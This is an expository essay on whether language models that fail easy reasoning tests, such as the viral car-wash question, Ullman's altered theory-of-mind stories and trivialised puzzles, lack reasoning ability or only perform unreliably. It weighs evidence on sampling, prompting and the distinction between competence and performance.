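# Whether an AI system that fails a reasoning test cannot reason or only reasons unreliably

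## What a failed reasoning test might mean

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly calculating which piece of text is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Researchers test how well a model reasons by giving it problems whose answers follow from the stated facts and some common knowledge, and counting the right answers. Models that solve hard mathematics still fail some problems that most people find easy. Researchers disagree about whether such a failure shows that the model cannot reason, or only that it failed to reason on that occasion.

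An easy problem became famous in February 2026. Someone who wants to wash their car asks, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" They should drive, because the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) traces the question to Kevin, a user of the social network Mastodon, who got the answer "walk" from Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. His post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, most reactions on social media came either from sceptics, who took the answers as proof that AI is not so intelligent after all, or from defenders, who blamed the question for leaving too much out.

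### The test of 53 models

Opper, a company whose gateway gives customers access to many firms' models through a single service, soon ran a larger test. Opper had a commercial interest in the results, and Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* ends by recommending the company's own tools as a remedy. But he published every answer, so anyone can check the counts.

Wunderlich sent the question to 53 models with each provider's default settings and no system prompt (the standing instructions a company can place before a user's question). Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and fill in a reasoning field. On a single run, 11 of the 53 chose "drive". He then ran every model ten more times, and only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Two models scored 8 of 10, GPT-5 scored 7, and twelve scored between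 1 and 6. The other 33 never got it right, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every Llama and Mistral model.

The single run was misleading in both directions. GLM-4.7 failed it but then scored 6 of 10, while Perplexity's Sonar passed it but then scored 0 of 10. Even Sonar's reasoning for its one right answer ignored where the car was. It argued that driving 50 meters pollutes less than walking, because walking burns calories and producing food takes energy.

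Wunderlich also compared the models with people. Rapidata, a company with a platform for collecting human feedback, showed 10,000 people the same question with the same two options and no further context, and 71.5% chose "drive". He doesn't say who they were or how Rapidata recruited them, and describes them as having "two buttons and no time to think". He puts 48 of the 53 models below the human figure, but by his own scores the number is 46. GPT-5's 7 of 10 is close to the 71.5% but measures something different, namely how often a single model succeeds over repeated attempts. The 71.5% is the share of people who succeeded, and it doesn't show whether any one of them would choose differently on a second try.

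### Default behaviour, reliability and ability

Opper's test measured default behaviour, which is what a system does when asked a plain question under its standard settings. The test was also zero-shot, meaning the prompt (the text given to the model) contained the question but no worked examples. A few-shot prompt would have started with some solved problems of the same kind, such as one about a person who wants a bicycle repaired and has to bring it to the shop.

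The ten repeats also measured reliability, which is how often a system succeeds when the same task is repeated under the same conditions. Capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, as opposed to what it did on one occasion. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from leaving out the conditions. For example, the claim that GPT-5.2 can answer the car-wash question may well be false with the default settings but true with one setting changed.

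"Reasoning" is harder to define because people disagree about what it requires. Most mean reaching a conclusion that follows from the given facts and background knowledge, by steps that would also work on a new case. They contrast it with association. Ordinary text often links short distances with walking, and a model can repeat that link without connecting the trip to its purpose. Some people insist that the right steps must take place inside the model, while others only require that it keep getting new cases right. Sonar's calorie argument shows why a single correct answer satisfies neither group.

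### Why one model gives two answers

Opper's raw results list GPT-5's ten answers to the same question under the same settings, in order: drive, drive, walk, drive, walk, drive, drive, walk, drive, drive. Its stated reason for "drive" was that the car had to be at the car wash, and its stated reasons for "walk" were speed, convenience and fuel.

The variation comes from sampling, the random selection these systems use to produce text. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. An early draw can determine the answer. If the first words are about how short the distance is, the answer will probably be to walk, whereas first words about the car make driving the likely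 answer.

A setting named temperature controls how much chance there is in the draw. With $z_i$ for the score of token $i$ and $T$ for the temperature, the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

In a simplified case where only "walk" and "drive" are possible and "walk" is ahead by one point, the model picks "drive" 27% of the time at temperature 1 and 12% of the time at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the software always takes the top-scoring token, so "drive" never appears. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 therefore cuts the test score from about 3 in 10 to 0 in 10 without changing anything inside the model. Jo ran his trials at temperature 0.7 because zero would have pushed the results towards all or nothing. Researchers can also skip the draw and compare the probabilities of the two words directly, as the controlled study *The Model Says Walk*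 (2026) did.

Ten runs is also a small number. A model that is right 25% of the time will score 0 of 10 in about 6% of such tests, and one that is right 90% of the time will score 10 of 10 in about 35%.

### Reasoning before the answer

The text a model writes before its answer also affects the answer. In 2022, as Jo recounts, Wei and colleagues showed that prompting a model to write out a series of intermediate steps first, called a chain of thought, improves its results on multi-step tasks. This works through the mechanism just described, in which every token already written affects the next one. Once the text contains "the car has to be at the car wash", the word "drive" becomes much more probable.

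Many newer models do this without being asked. A reasoning mode is a setting in which a model produces reasoning before it answers, and it may be on or off by default. OpenAI's scale for this, "reasoning effort", runs from "none" to "max", although each model supports only some of the levels. (OpenAI uses "reasoning mode" for something else, the choice between a standard and a "pro" way of running a model.) GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's newest models, does not support "none".

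Default reasoning settings explain much of why GPT-5 did far better than its two successors in Opper's results. GPT-5 reasons at medium effort by default, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 default to no reasoning, according to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* and OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* page respectively. So a test at default settings compared a model that reasoned first with two that did not. The defaults cannot fully explain the results, because GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano also default to medium effort and both scored 0 of 10.

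Another uncertainty about Opper's set-up is whether a model filled in the reasoning field before or after it chose, which Wunderlich does not say. If the model filled it in first, the field worked as a short chain of thought; otherwise it held only a justification for a choice already made.

### Four explanations of a failure

On the same test, GPT-5.2 scored 0 of 10, GPT-5 scored 7 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 10. The perfect score shows that a language model can answer the question in this format. (Claude Opus 4.6 had probably not memorized the answer, since the question was so new.) GPT-5 seems to have the ability but apply it unreliably. GPT-5.2's zero is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, have it but not use it unless something prompts it to, or have it but be blocked by something in the test. Wunderlich reads the zeros both ways. Of the 33 models that scored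 zero, he writes that the correct answer "isn't accessible to them", but he later writes that models "don't fail because they lack the capability".

The way to separate the explanations is to change something and ask again.

| If the ability is… | Same question repeated | Question reworded | Reasoning mode on |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | Wrong every time, apart from lucky guesses | Still wrong, unless the new wording gives the answer away | Still wrong, at greater length |
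| present but unreliable | Some right, some wrong | Still mixed, perhaps in other proportions | Right more often, but not always |
| present but not used by default | Wrong nearly every time | Wrong in other plain wordings, right if the prompt asks for the purpose of the trip | Right nearly every time |
| present but blocked by the test | Wrong, usually in the same way | Right once the obstacle is gone | Little change while the obstacle remains |

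Repeating the test mainly helps identify the unreliable models, because three of the four rows are consistent with a string of wrong answers. The other two columns are more useful for telling the rows apart.

For GPT-5.2, reasoning mode seems to make the difference. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Horrocks (2026) gave ordinary chat products a reworded version of the question ("My car is dirty. The carwash is 100 feet away.") in May 2026. GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all failed with thinking switched off, and all except GPT-5.4 passed with it on. In felix089's *“Car Wash” test with 53 models*, the Hacker News thread that announced Opper's results, an anonymous commenter reported that GPT-5.2 answered correctly ten times out of ten with thinking enabled. Neither result is strong evidence alone, because Horrocks ran each setting once and, as he explains in *The Carwash Test*, counted only the first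 answer in a fresh chat, while the commenter posted no transcripts. But the results agree with each other and with the published defaults, so the best reading of GPT-5.2's score of zero is that the ability to reason is present but not used by default.

Turning thinking on does not help every model. In the same batch, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.6 failed with thinking on and with thinking off. In April, Horrocks had seen DeepSeek R1 reach the right answer in its reasoning, then classify the question as a riddle and switch to "walk".

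Rewording matters more for Claude Sonnet 4.5, another model that scored zero. Jo also got 0 of 20 correct answers from it with the bare question (at 100 meters), but 17 of 20 with a prompt that made it write down the situation and the task before recommending anything. That is hard to explain if the model simply lacks the ability, though a sceptic can reply that the prompt supplied part of the reasoning. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 similar traps and called the problem a failure of "elicitation, not competence", meaning that the models have the knowledge but fail to draw on it.

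The test itself may contribute to a failure. Several people on Hacker News objected that the question never says where the car is. It could already be at the car wash, and a forced choice leaves no room to ask. The objection is fair, but the missing location explains only part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure, since the model was right on just 6 of 20 trials when Jo's prompt stated that the car was parked in the driveway. The product around a model can also affect the result. Horrocks got the same wrong answer, word for word, from all four GPT models with thinking off, and concluded that they shared a response path. GPT-5.2 with thinking off then passed inside Microsoft's Copilot, but his prompt there also told it to use only its own reasoning, so either the product or the extra wording may have made the difference.

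More than a quarter of Rapidata's human participants chose "walk", but nobody concludes that they don't know a car has to be at the car wash. Haste, inattention or having only two buttons to choose from are much more likely causes. One of the main questions in the dispute is whether to interpret a model's wrong answer as charitably.

Asking the question again today would not settle the matter. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, told the company's magazine that the question no longer works because models have learned it from Reddit. She may have overstated this, since "walk" still won a majority in two undated polls that Opper ran on its newer polling site, with 28 of 44 votes and 37 of 50. But any model that now passes on the original wording could have memorized the answer, which is a good reason to reword the question.

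Some researchers hold that failing a problem this easy shows that the model cannot reason, even if it solves other problems. Others distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, the behaviour on a particular test, and hold that a failure shows only poor performance until someone has ruled out other causes. Still others credit a system with an ability only when it succeeds reliably under conditions the tester has stated.

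## The view that failing easy problems shows reasoning is missing

Sceptics accept that language models solve many hard problems. They base their case on examples where a model solves one problem and then fails another that differs only trivially. A person who had worked out the first answer would have no trouble with the second, so sceptics suspect that the model never worked out the first answer.

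1. To reason about a problem is to apply a rule that leads from the relevant facts to the answer, whatever words describe those facts.
2. A model solves a problem but fails a variant that falls under the same rule.
3. A system that had applied the rule to the first problem would also have solved the variant. (This is the premise that opponents deny.)
4. So the model did not apply the rule to the first problem. It got the right answer some other way, perhaps by repeating a solution from its training data.

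Some opponents say a variant can require something besides the rule, such as careful counting, and the model may have failed at that. Others say a model can have the rule but apply it only some of the time, as GPT-5 seemed to do with the car wash. Sceptics answer that a model whose success depends on irrelevant wording is not following a rule in any ordinary sense.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion applies to only one kind of problem. To show that the model cannot reason, a sceptic has to find the same pattern in many kinds, which is why the evidence ranges from children's stories to brainteasers.

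### Stories about what people believe

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. Psychologists test it in children with stories in which a character believes something false. Kosinski gave such stories to language models, found that the best did about as well as nine-year-olds, and concluded that theory of mind may have emerged in the models. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) altered Kosinski's stories and gave them to GPT-3.5, one of the models Kosinski had tested.

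In one of the originals, a bag full of popcorn has a label that reads "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, reads the label. The model has to continue the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of". GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer, "chocolate", a probability of 99%. In the other original, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves the cat to a box, and John comes back. GPT-3.5 gave a 98% probability to the correct answer, that John thinks the cat is in the basket. Ullman made four changes to each story.

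| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to the old answer, now wrong |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her the bag holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around the room | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
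| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

In one case, GPT-3.5 favoured the right answer, "popcorn", by 58% to 36%, when the story with the transparent bag ended "She is delighted to have found this bag. She loves eating". Ullman had first reported a failure here too, but later traced it to an accidental double space in his prompt. A sceptic can count this as another sign of fragility, since an extra space should not affect reasoning about beliefs, but it also shows how easily a tester can cause a failure by mistake.

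Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than a high average. Suppose a machine answers a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly and then completely fails at 213 × 261. Nobody should credit it with 99% success at multiplication, because it could have memorized the small products, and its failure on the large one shows that it has no general method. This argument is sound when memory could explain the successes and the failed case requires only the rule. The multiplication example fits only partly, because 213 × 261 also takes more steps, and people make mistakes on long calculations too. (A similar dispute surrounds *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 study by Shojaee and colleagues that used puzzles of increasing length.) Ullman's stories support his argument better than the multiplication example does, because they are hardly longer than the originals.

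It is less clear whether they require only theory of mind. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty, Bergen and Jones (2024) tried to find where models went wrong in stories about transparent containers. They ran each version of 14 stories 20 times on 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each question offered two answers, so guessing would score 50%. Both models scored about 20%, which means that the label was leading them to the wrong answer.

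The researchers then spelled out one missing inference at a time. Calling the container "see-through" made no difference. Adding that the character looks at the container raised GPT-4's score to 40%, and adding that she "recognizes what is inside" raised it to 90%. Two controls tested whether the extra sentence or the mention of a mental state explained the improvement. GPT-4 scored only 27% when the character recognizes what the label says and 56% when she "visualizes" the contents. GPT-3.5 never scored far above chance.

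Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 could reason about the belief but missed the common-sense fact that people recognize what they see through a clear container. *Understanding Large Language Models*, an overview from July 2026, reports the same diagnosis for many such errors and gives as a reason that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. This counts against the third premise, because the variant did require something extra. But a sceptic could fairly reply that working out what someone knows from what she can see is a large part of theory of mind, and that telling the model she recognizes the contents comes close to giving it the answer.

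Ullman later moved some way towards his opponents. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, warn that altered stories bring in auxiliary demands, which are things a test requires other than the ability it is meant to measure. They cite an experiment in which people also did worse on the altered stories, though still much better than models. Ullman's first paper had assumed that such changes are trivial for humans.

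Hu and colleagues also explain that the two camps mean different things by theory of mind. Researchers who credit models with it usually mean that the models give the answers people give, while those who deny it usually mean that the models don't reach those answers by the computation people use, so both can be right. Hu and colleagues think researchers should study the computation. This is close to the first premise of the sceptical argument, but they no longer treat a failed variant as enough to show that the computation is missing.

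### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

The same dispute arose over letter-string problems. If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", what should "i j k l" change to? The last letter moves one place forward, so the answer is "i j k m". Webb and colleagues, in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), gave problems like this to GPT-3 and to 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 did better overall than the students.

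GPT-3 had read the ordinary alphabet many times, so critics tested it on shuffled ones. If an alphabet begins q, f, m, t, then replacing the last letter of "q f m" with the next letter in that alphabet gives "q f t". *Response* (2023) applied the third premise to alphabets, arguing that a model that really reasons by analogy should do about as well whatever the order of the letters. GPT-3 did worse on the shuffled alphabets, and the paper concluded that the original claim might not hold up. Lewis and Mitchell also found that models did worse with shuffled alphabets.

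Webb, Holyoak and Lu answered in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that problems with a shuffled alphabet test counting. To find the letter after m, a model has to locate m in an unfamiliar list and step along it, and one of the critics' variants used steps of more than one place. A model might see the analogy but lose count. Webb and his colleagues therefore let GPT-4 write and run computer code, which it used to look up the positions of letters. GPT-4 reached roughly human accuracy with code but did as badly as the critics had reported without it.

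Lewis and Mitchell's longer study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), came out seven months later. They compared people with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on alphabets with 0, 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and on an alphabet made of symbols. They also included comprehension checks. In one, the model was given the new alphabet and a letter, and had to name the next letter. If a model can do this and still fails the analogy, trouble finding letters can't fully explain the failure. But the check covers only single steps, so it can't rule out that a model loses count over longer ones.

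The experiment with code weakens the sceptics' case more than the belief stories do, because the tool supplied only letter positions and the model still had to work out the analogy. Sceptics can still point out that the human participants needed no such tool. Both sides studied GPT-4 or older models, so the exchange is now mainly useful for showing that researchers should measure the extra demand of a variant separately before treating failure on it as a failure to reason.

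### Puzzles made trivial

A more direct way to avoid extra demands is to make the variant easier than the original. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) does this with "unpuzzles", which are 97 well-known puzzles with a few words or numbers changed in each to make the answer obvious.

One of the originals is about 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to work out whether they could all end up the same colour. They could not, because each meeting takes one chameleon from each of two colours and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two colours changes by either 0 or 3. For all the chameleons to end up one colour, the other two colours must both reach zero, so their starting difference must be a multiple of 3. The starting differences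 are 2, 2 and 4. In the unpuzzle there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

Every model did worse on the easy versions. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 79.4% on the puzzles to 17.5% on the unpuzzles, GPT-4o from 75.3% to 19.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93.8% to 62.9%. OpenAI's o3 had the smallest drop, from 87.6% to 74.2%. The researchers also read the solutions and found that 22 of o1's 97 answers were wrong because they nearly repeated the solution to the original puzzle. On the chameleon unpuzzle, o1 correctly answered "yes", but only after working through the old argument about remainders and finding that it no longer ruled anything out. It never mentioned that purple and yellow chameleons could pair off.

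Malek and colleagues then ran a test that is useful to both sides. For 64 of the unpuzzles, they wrote a version with the same logic in a different setting. In one, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever two fans of different teams meet, both switch to the third team.

| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
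| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All the models in the study did better in the new setting. To a sceptic, this shows the first premise failing, because the answers changed with the wording even though the logic stayed the same. An opponent can reply that a model which solves the problem about football fans can evidently do the logic, so its failure on the chameleon problem can't come from an inability to do it. Statements by Malek and colleagues support both views. They write that the failures are "not because the models do not know how to reason about easy problems", but also that models "mimic training data rather than performing true reasoning".

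The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because one is about whether a model used the relevant rule and the other is about whether it had the rule. The copied solutions are good evidence that a model often wasn't using the rule on the unpuzzles it failed, but the better scores in the new setting suggest that it often had it. The third premise conflates the two. It takes a model's failure to use a rule on one problem as proof that the model didn't use it on another, when a memorized solution may have interfered on the problem it failed.

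In the new setting, GPT-4o still failed 48% of these problems and o1 failed 41%, although the answers were meant to be obvious and the famous wording was gone. Those errors are harder to explain by memorized wording. o3 did slightly better on the unpuzzles than on the puzzles, but each of the 64 problems is worth about 1.6 points, so a difference of two points means nothing, and o3's gain of five points in the new setting is only about three problems.

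### Whether a better prompt closes the gap

If a memorized solution interferes with a model's reasoning, a warning in the prompt might be enough to prevent this. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tried such a warning in *PHANTOM RECALL*. They wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, keeping the general form of the reasoning but changing the answer. They asked every model to reason step by step before answering, so a lack of written reasoning can't explain the failures.

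The leading models solved nearly all the original problems, but on the variants o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. The typical error, which gives the paper its name, was to repeat the standard solution confidently when it no longer applied. Reasoning models did better but still failed many variants. o3 solved 48 that GPT-4o missed and missed only 3 that GPT-4o solved, and both missed 57.

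The researchers then added prohibitions to the prompt, such as "Do not make assumptions about missing information". They report the effect for five open models, all of which improved.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.7% | 56.4% |
| Phi 4 | 32.2% | 38.3% |
| InternLM | 26.8% | 36.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 30.9% | 35.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1% | 27.5% |

The gains range from 4.7 to 10.1 points, or 7% to 14% of the distance to a perfect score. Sceptics can fairly say that the problem remained after the obvious remedy, but the remedy was mild and was tried on fairly weak models. None of the quoted instructions includes the warning a person would most want, that the puzzle may differ from a famous one.

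Some of the variants are also harder than the argument requires. One asks how a dog crossed a river on a hot day with heavy rain without using the bridge or getting any of its fur wet. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variants, including this one, as multiple-choice questions to limit the possible answers. The options here were that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. Given the weather, the bald dog is the better answer, but plenty of people would miss that, so a model's failure on this riddle can't show that it lacks something people have.

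### Which failures would be fundamental

The case that models cannot reason depends partly on whether these failures come from how language models are built or from something narrower. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), divides failures into three types. Fundamental failures are intrinsic to the architecture and affect many tasks. Application-specific limitations appear in a particular domain where people expect competence. Robustness issues are inconsistent results across minor variations of a task.

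Premise 2 describes a robustness issue, while "cannot reason" claims a fundamental failure, so the sceptic needs an argument from the first to the second. The survey by Song and colleagues doesn't provide one, because its types overlap. They treat failures of theory of mind as a limitation in one domain that also makes models less robust. They class weak "inhibitory control", where models stick to learned patterns after the context has changed, as a fundamental failure that also shows up as a robustness issue. That description fits the unpuzzles well. They cite some work that attributes such failures to the training objective, which rewards a model for continuing text in the statistically likely way, and other work that attributes them to the way attention (how a model weighs different parts of its input) spreads out under complex tasks. They say explicitly that they don't aim to settle whether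 models reason as humans do.

One test of whether a failure is fundamental is whether it persists as models of the same basic kind improve. Malek and colleagues report that newer models and reasoning models did better on the trivialized puzzles, with the drop in accuracy shrinking from 62 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 13 for o3. This fits poorly with the idea that the architecture makes such problems impossible to solve, though it's compatible with the architecture making failures likely and training reducing them.

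These scores only cover models up to the first half of 2025. Newer models have long since overtaken those, so the scores don't show how often a current model would fail. As with the car-wash question, newer models may also have learned the old items, since Malek and colleagues put their puzzles online. For this reason, Ullman declined to publish a systematic generator of altered stories, and he joked that his paper was probably already making life harder for later researchers. Hu and colleagues use the term "training away" for cases where a developer corrects the failures that critics have published, which raises the score without changing the model's method. A fair rerun needs new variants, and preferably a model that anyone can download, so that nobody can alter it between tests.

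### Passing a test without understanding

The evidence so far concerns failures, but Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) ask in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* why passing an exam should count in a model's favour. Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every example wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake.

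The researchers make this precise. Let $X$ be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation $f$ marks each as valid (1) or invalid (0), and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. Let $F_h$ be the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone set $S$ is a minimal set of questions for which

$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \ \text{for every } x \in S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

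A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must have understood the concept. This guarantee holds only for interpretations in $F_h$, the ones a person could have. A model that misunderstands the concept in a way no person would can answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages. A human exam is therefore a valid test for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

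The leading example is from GPT-4o. The model correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it ended the third line with "soft", where it needed a rhyme for "out". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't.

To measure how common this is, the researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Their "potemkin rate", the rate of failure at using a concept the model has correctly defined, was 0.55 for judging whether something is an example of the concept and 0.40 for both producing and editing an example.

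The first figure needs care. Judging an example is a yes-or-no question that a coin would get right half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 stand for guessing. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that a little over a quarter of the answers were wrong. They did not double the other two, so those models really did fail 40% of the time. (The conference text prints 0.44 for the first figure, but its own rows for the seven models average 0.55, which is the overall figure in the version of *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) posted online.)

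A second, automated procedure had each model write new questions about a concept, answer them and then grade its own answers. This gave a rate of 0.62, which is also doubled, so models disagreed with the expected grade about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call the rate a lower bound, arguing that the model has misunderstood something whether the answer or the grade is wrong. That holds only if every error is a misunderstanding. A model that understands a concept but slips once, in answering or in grading, also raises the rate. Their argument therefore assumes that an occasional error shows that an ability is missing, which is the point in dispute.

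They also tested for incoherence more directly, by having a model produce an example of a concept and then asking it separately whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 did so in about 2%. Yet o3-mini's rate on the automated procedure was 0.66, worse than GPT-4o's 0.46. Reasoning before answering evidently made these models more consistent about their own examples but not more reliable at answering and grading new questions.

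The weakest part of the study is its treatment of human understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that anyone who can clearly define a haiku understands haikus, but students often memorize definitions they can't use. To show that the tasks weren't too hard, the researchers give examples of errors that a person who understood the concept would not make. A score from people who had passed the same definition test would have been better evidence. The human failure rate is probably well below 40%, but it isn't zero, and only the difference between the human and model rates is evidence of something specific to models.

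They also tried a stricter entrance test, which required four correct uses of a concept as well as the definition. The share of cases in which a model then got all ten further questions right rose from 0.19 to 0.40. They call the gain modest, but the share doubled on a harsh measure. A model that is right 85% of the time on each question would get all ten right only about 20% of the time.

The central point holds despite these criticisms, and Ullman had made an informal version of it in 2023. Kosinski had argued that if models pass the tests used on children, then either models have theory of mind or the tests don't measure it. Ullman replied that a test can be good for children and bad for machines, because we know that children are built differently and learn from far less text. The same argument also limits what sceptics can conclude from failures. If models misunderstand in ways that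 people don't, they may also fail in ways that people don't, so an error that would prove ignorance in a person may not prove it in a model. GPT-4o knew the rhyme scheme and could tell that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme, but it still wrote the line. A person who did that would seem not to have understood the scheme, but the model may have had all the knowledge it needed and failed to combine it.

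## The view that failure shows only poor performance

People who hold this view accept that GPT-4o wrote a line that doesn't rhyme, but they deny that this shows the model couldn't have written one that does. They rely on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction, in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), between competence, which is a human speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, which is the speaker's actual use of it and also depends on memory and attention. For example, English grammar allows one clause inside another, so "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" is a correct sentence. Hardly anyone understands it at first hearing, but most people can work out on paper that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse died. Chomsky attributed such failures to limited memory rather than to a gap in the speaker's knowledge of grammar.

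### Human errors on a card task

In the 1960s, the psychologist Peter Wason devised a logic problem that most intelligent adults fail. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards one must turn over to check the rule "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other." The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people pick A alone or A and 4, and usually fewer than one in ten get it right.

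People do much better on some versions with familiar content. Griggs and Cox (1982) asked students in Florida to imagine they were police officers enforcing the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. The cards showed beer, Coke, and the ages 16 and 22. Nearly three quarters of the students correctly picked the beer and the 16-year-old. Familiar words alone don't guarantee this, since Manktelow and Evans (1979) found no improvement with rules that paired foods with drinks, such as haddock with gin. The beer version also changes the task, because participants look for someone breaking a rule instead of checking whether the rule is true.

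The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981) that no reasoning experiment can show ordinary adults to be incompetent reasoners. On his account, a rule of reasoning is correct if it fits people's intuitions after careful thought, because nothing else could justify it. A theory of human reasoning competence has to start from the same intuitions, so the rules people are competent in must be the same as the correct rules. Every error then needs an explanation other than incompetence. The test may have created a kind of illusion, as Cohen thought Wason's task did, the person may lack some specialist training, or the psychologist may have marked the answers by the wrong standard.

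The main objection is to Cohen's first step. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had already pointed out in 1980 that people can think carefully about a bad rule and still accept it. Their example was the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a number which hasn't come up for a while is due. A logic textbook from 1874 presented it as sound reasoning. Cohen's step works for grammar because the speakers of a language collectively determine what counts as correct, but gamblers don't determine the odds, so they can all be wrong about them.

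Without Cohen's guarantee, anyone who attributes an error to poor performance needs evidence about that particular error. This also applies to language models, because nobody derives the rules of logic from their outputs.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), drawing much of his evidence from vision. Image classifiers sometimes label a meaningless pattern as an everyday object. This doesn't show that they see nothing like people do, because a classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels and can't answer "a meaningless pattern". When Zhou and Firestone showed people such patterns and asked them to guess the machine's label, they picked it more often than chance. Firestone concluded that a fair comparison has to put people and machines under similar constraints. In the textbook *Agentic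 Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) tell students that a single success or failure doesn't settle whether a system has a capacity.

### What can hide an ability

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, by the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2026), gives the fullest account for language models. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under fair testing conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and an anxious student who knows the material may perform badly. So success and failure are both defeasible evidence about competence, meaning that further facts can overturn what they suggest. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people discount a language model's successes as possible tricks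 but accept its failures as showing that it lacks competence.

Their definition doesn't require a model to reach its answers the way people do. A model that had learned a general method of addition would be competent at addition even if no human added that way. They therefore disagree with researchers who equate an ability such as theory of mind with the computation people use.

Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that can hide a model's competence: extra demands in the task (as in the altered belief stories), limits on how much the model can compute before answering, and interference from other processes inside it.

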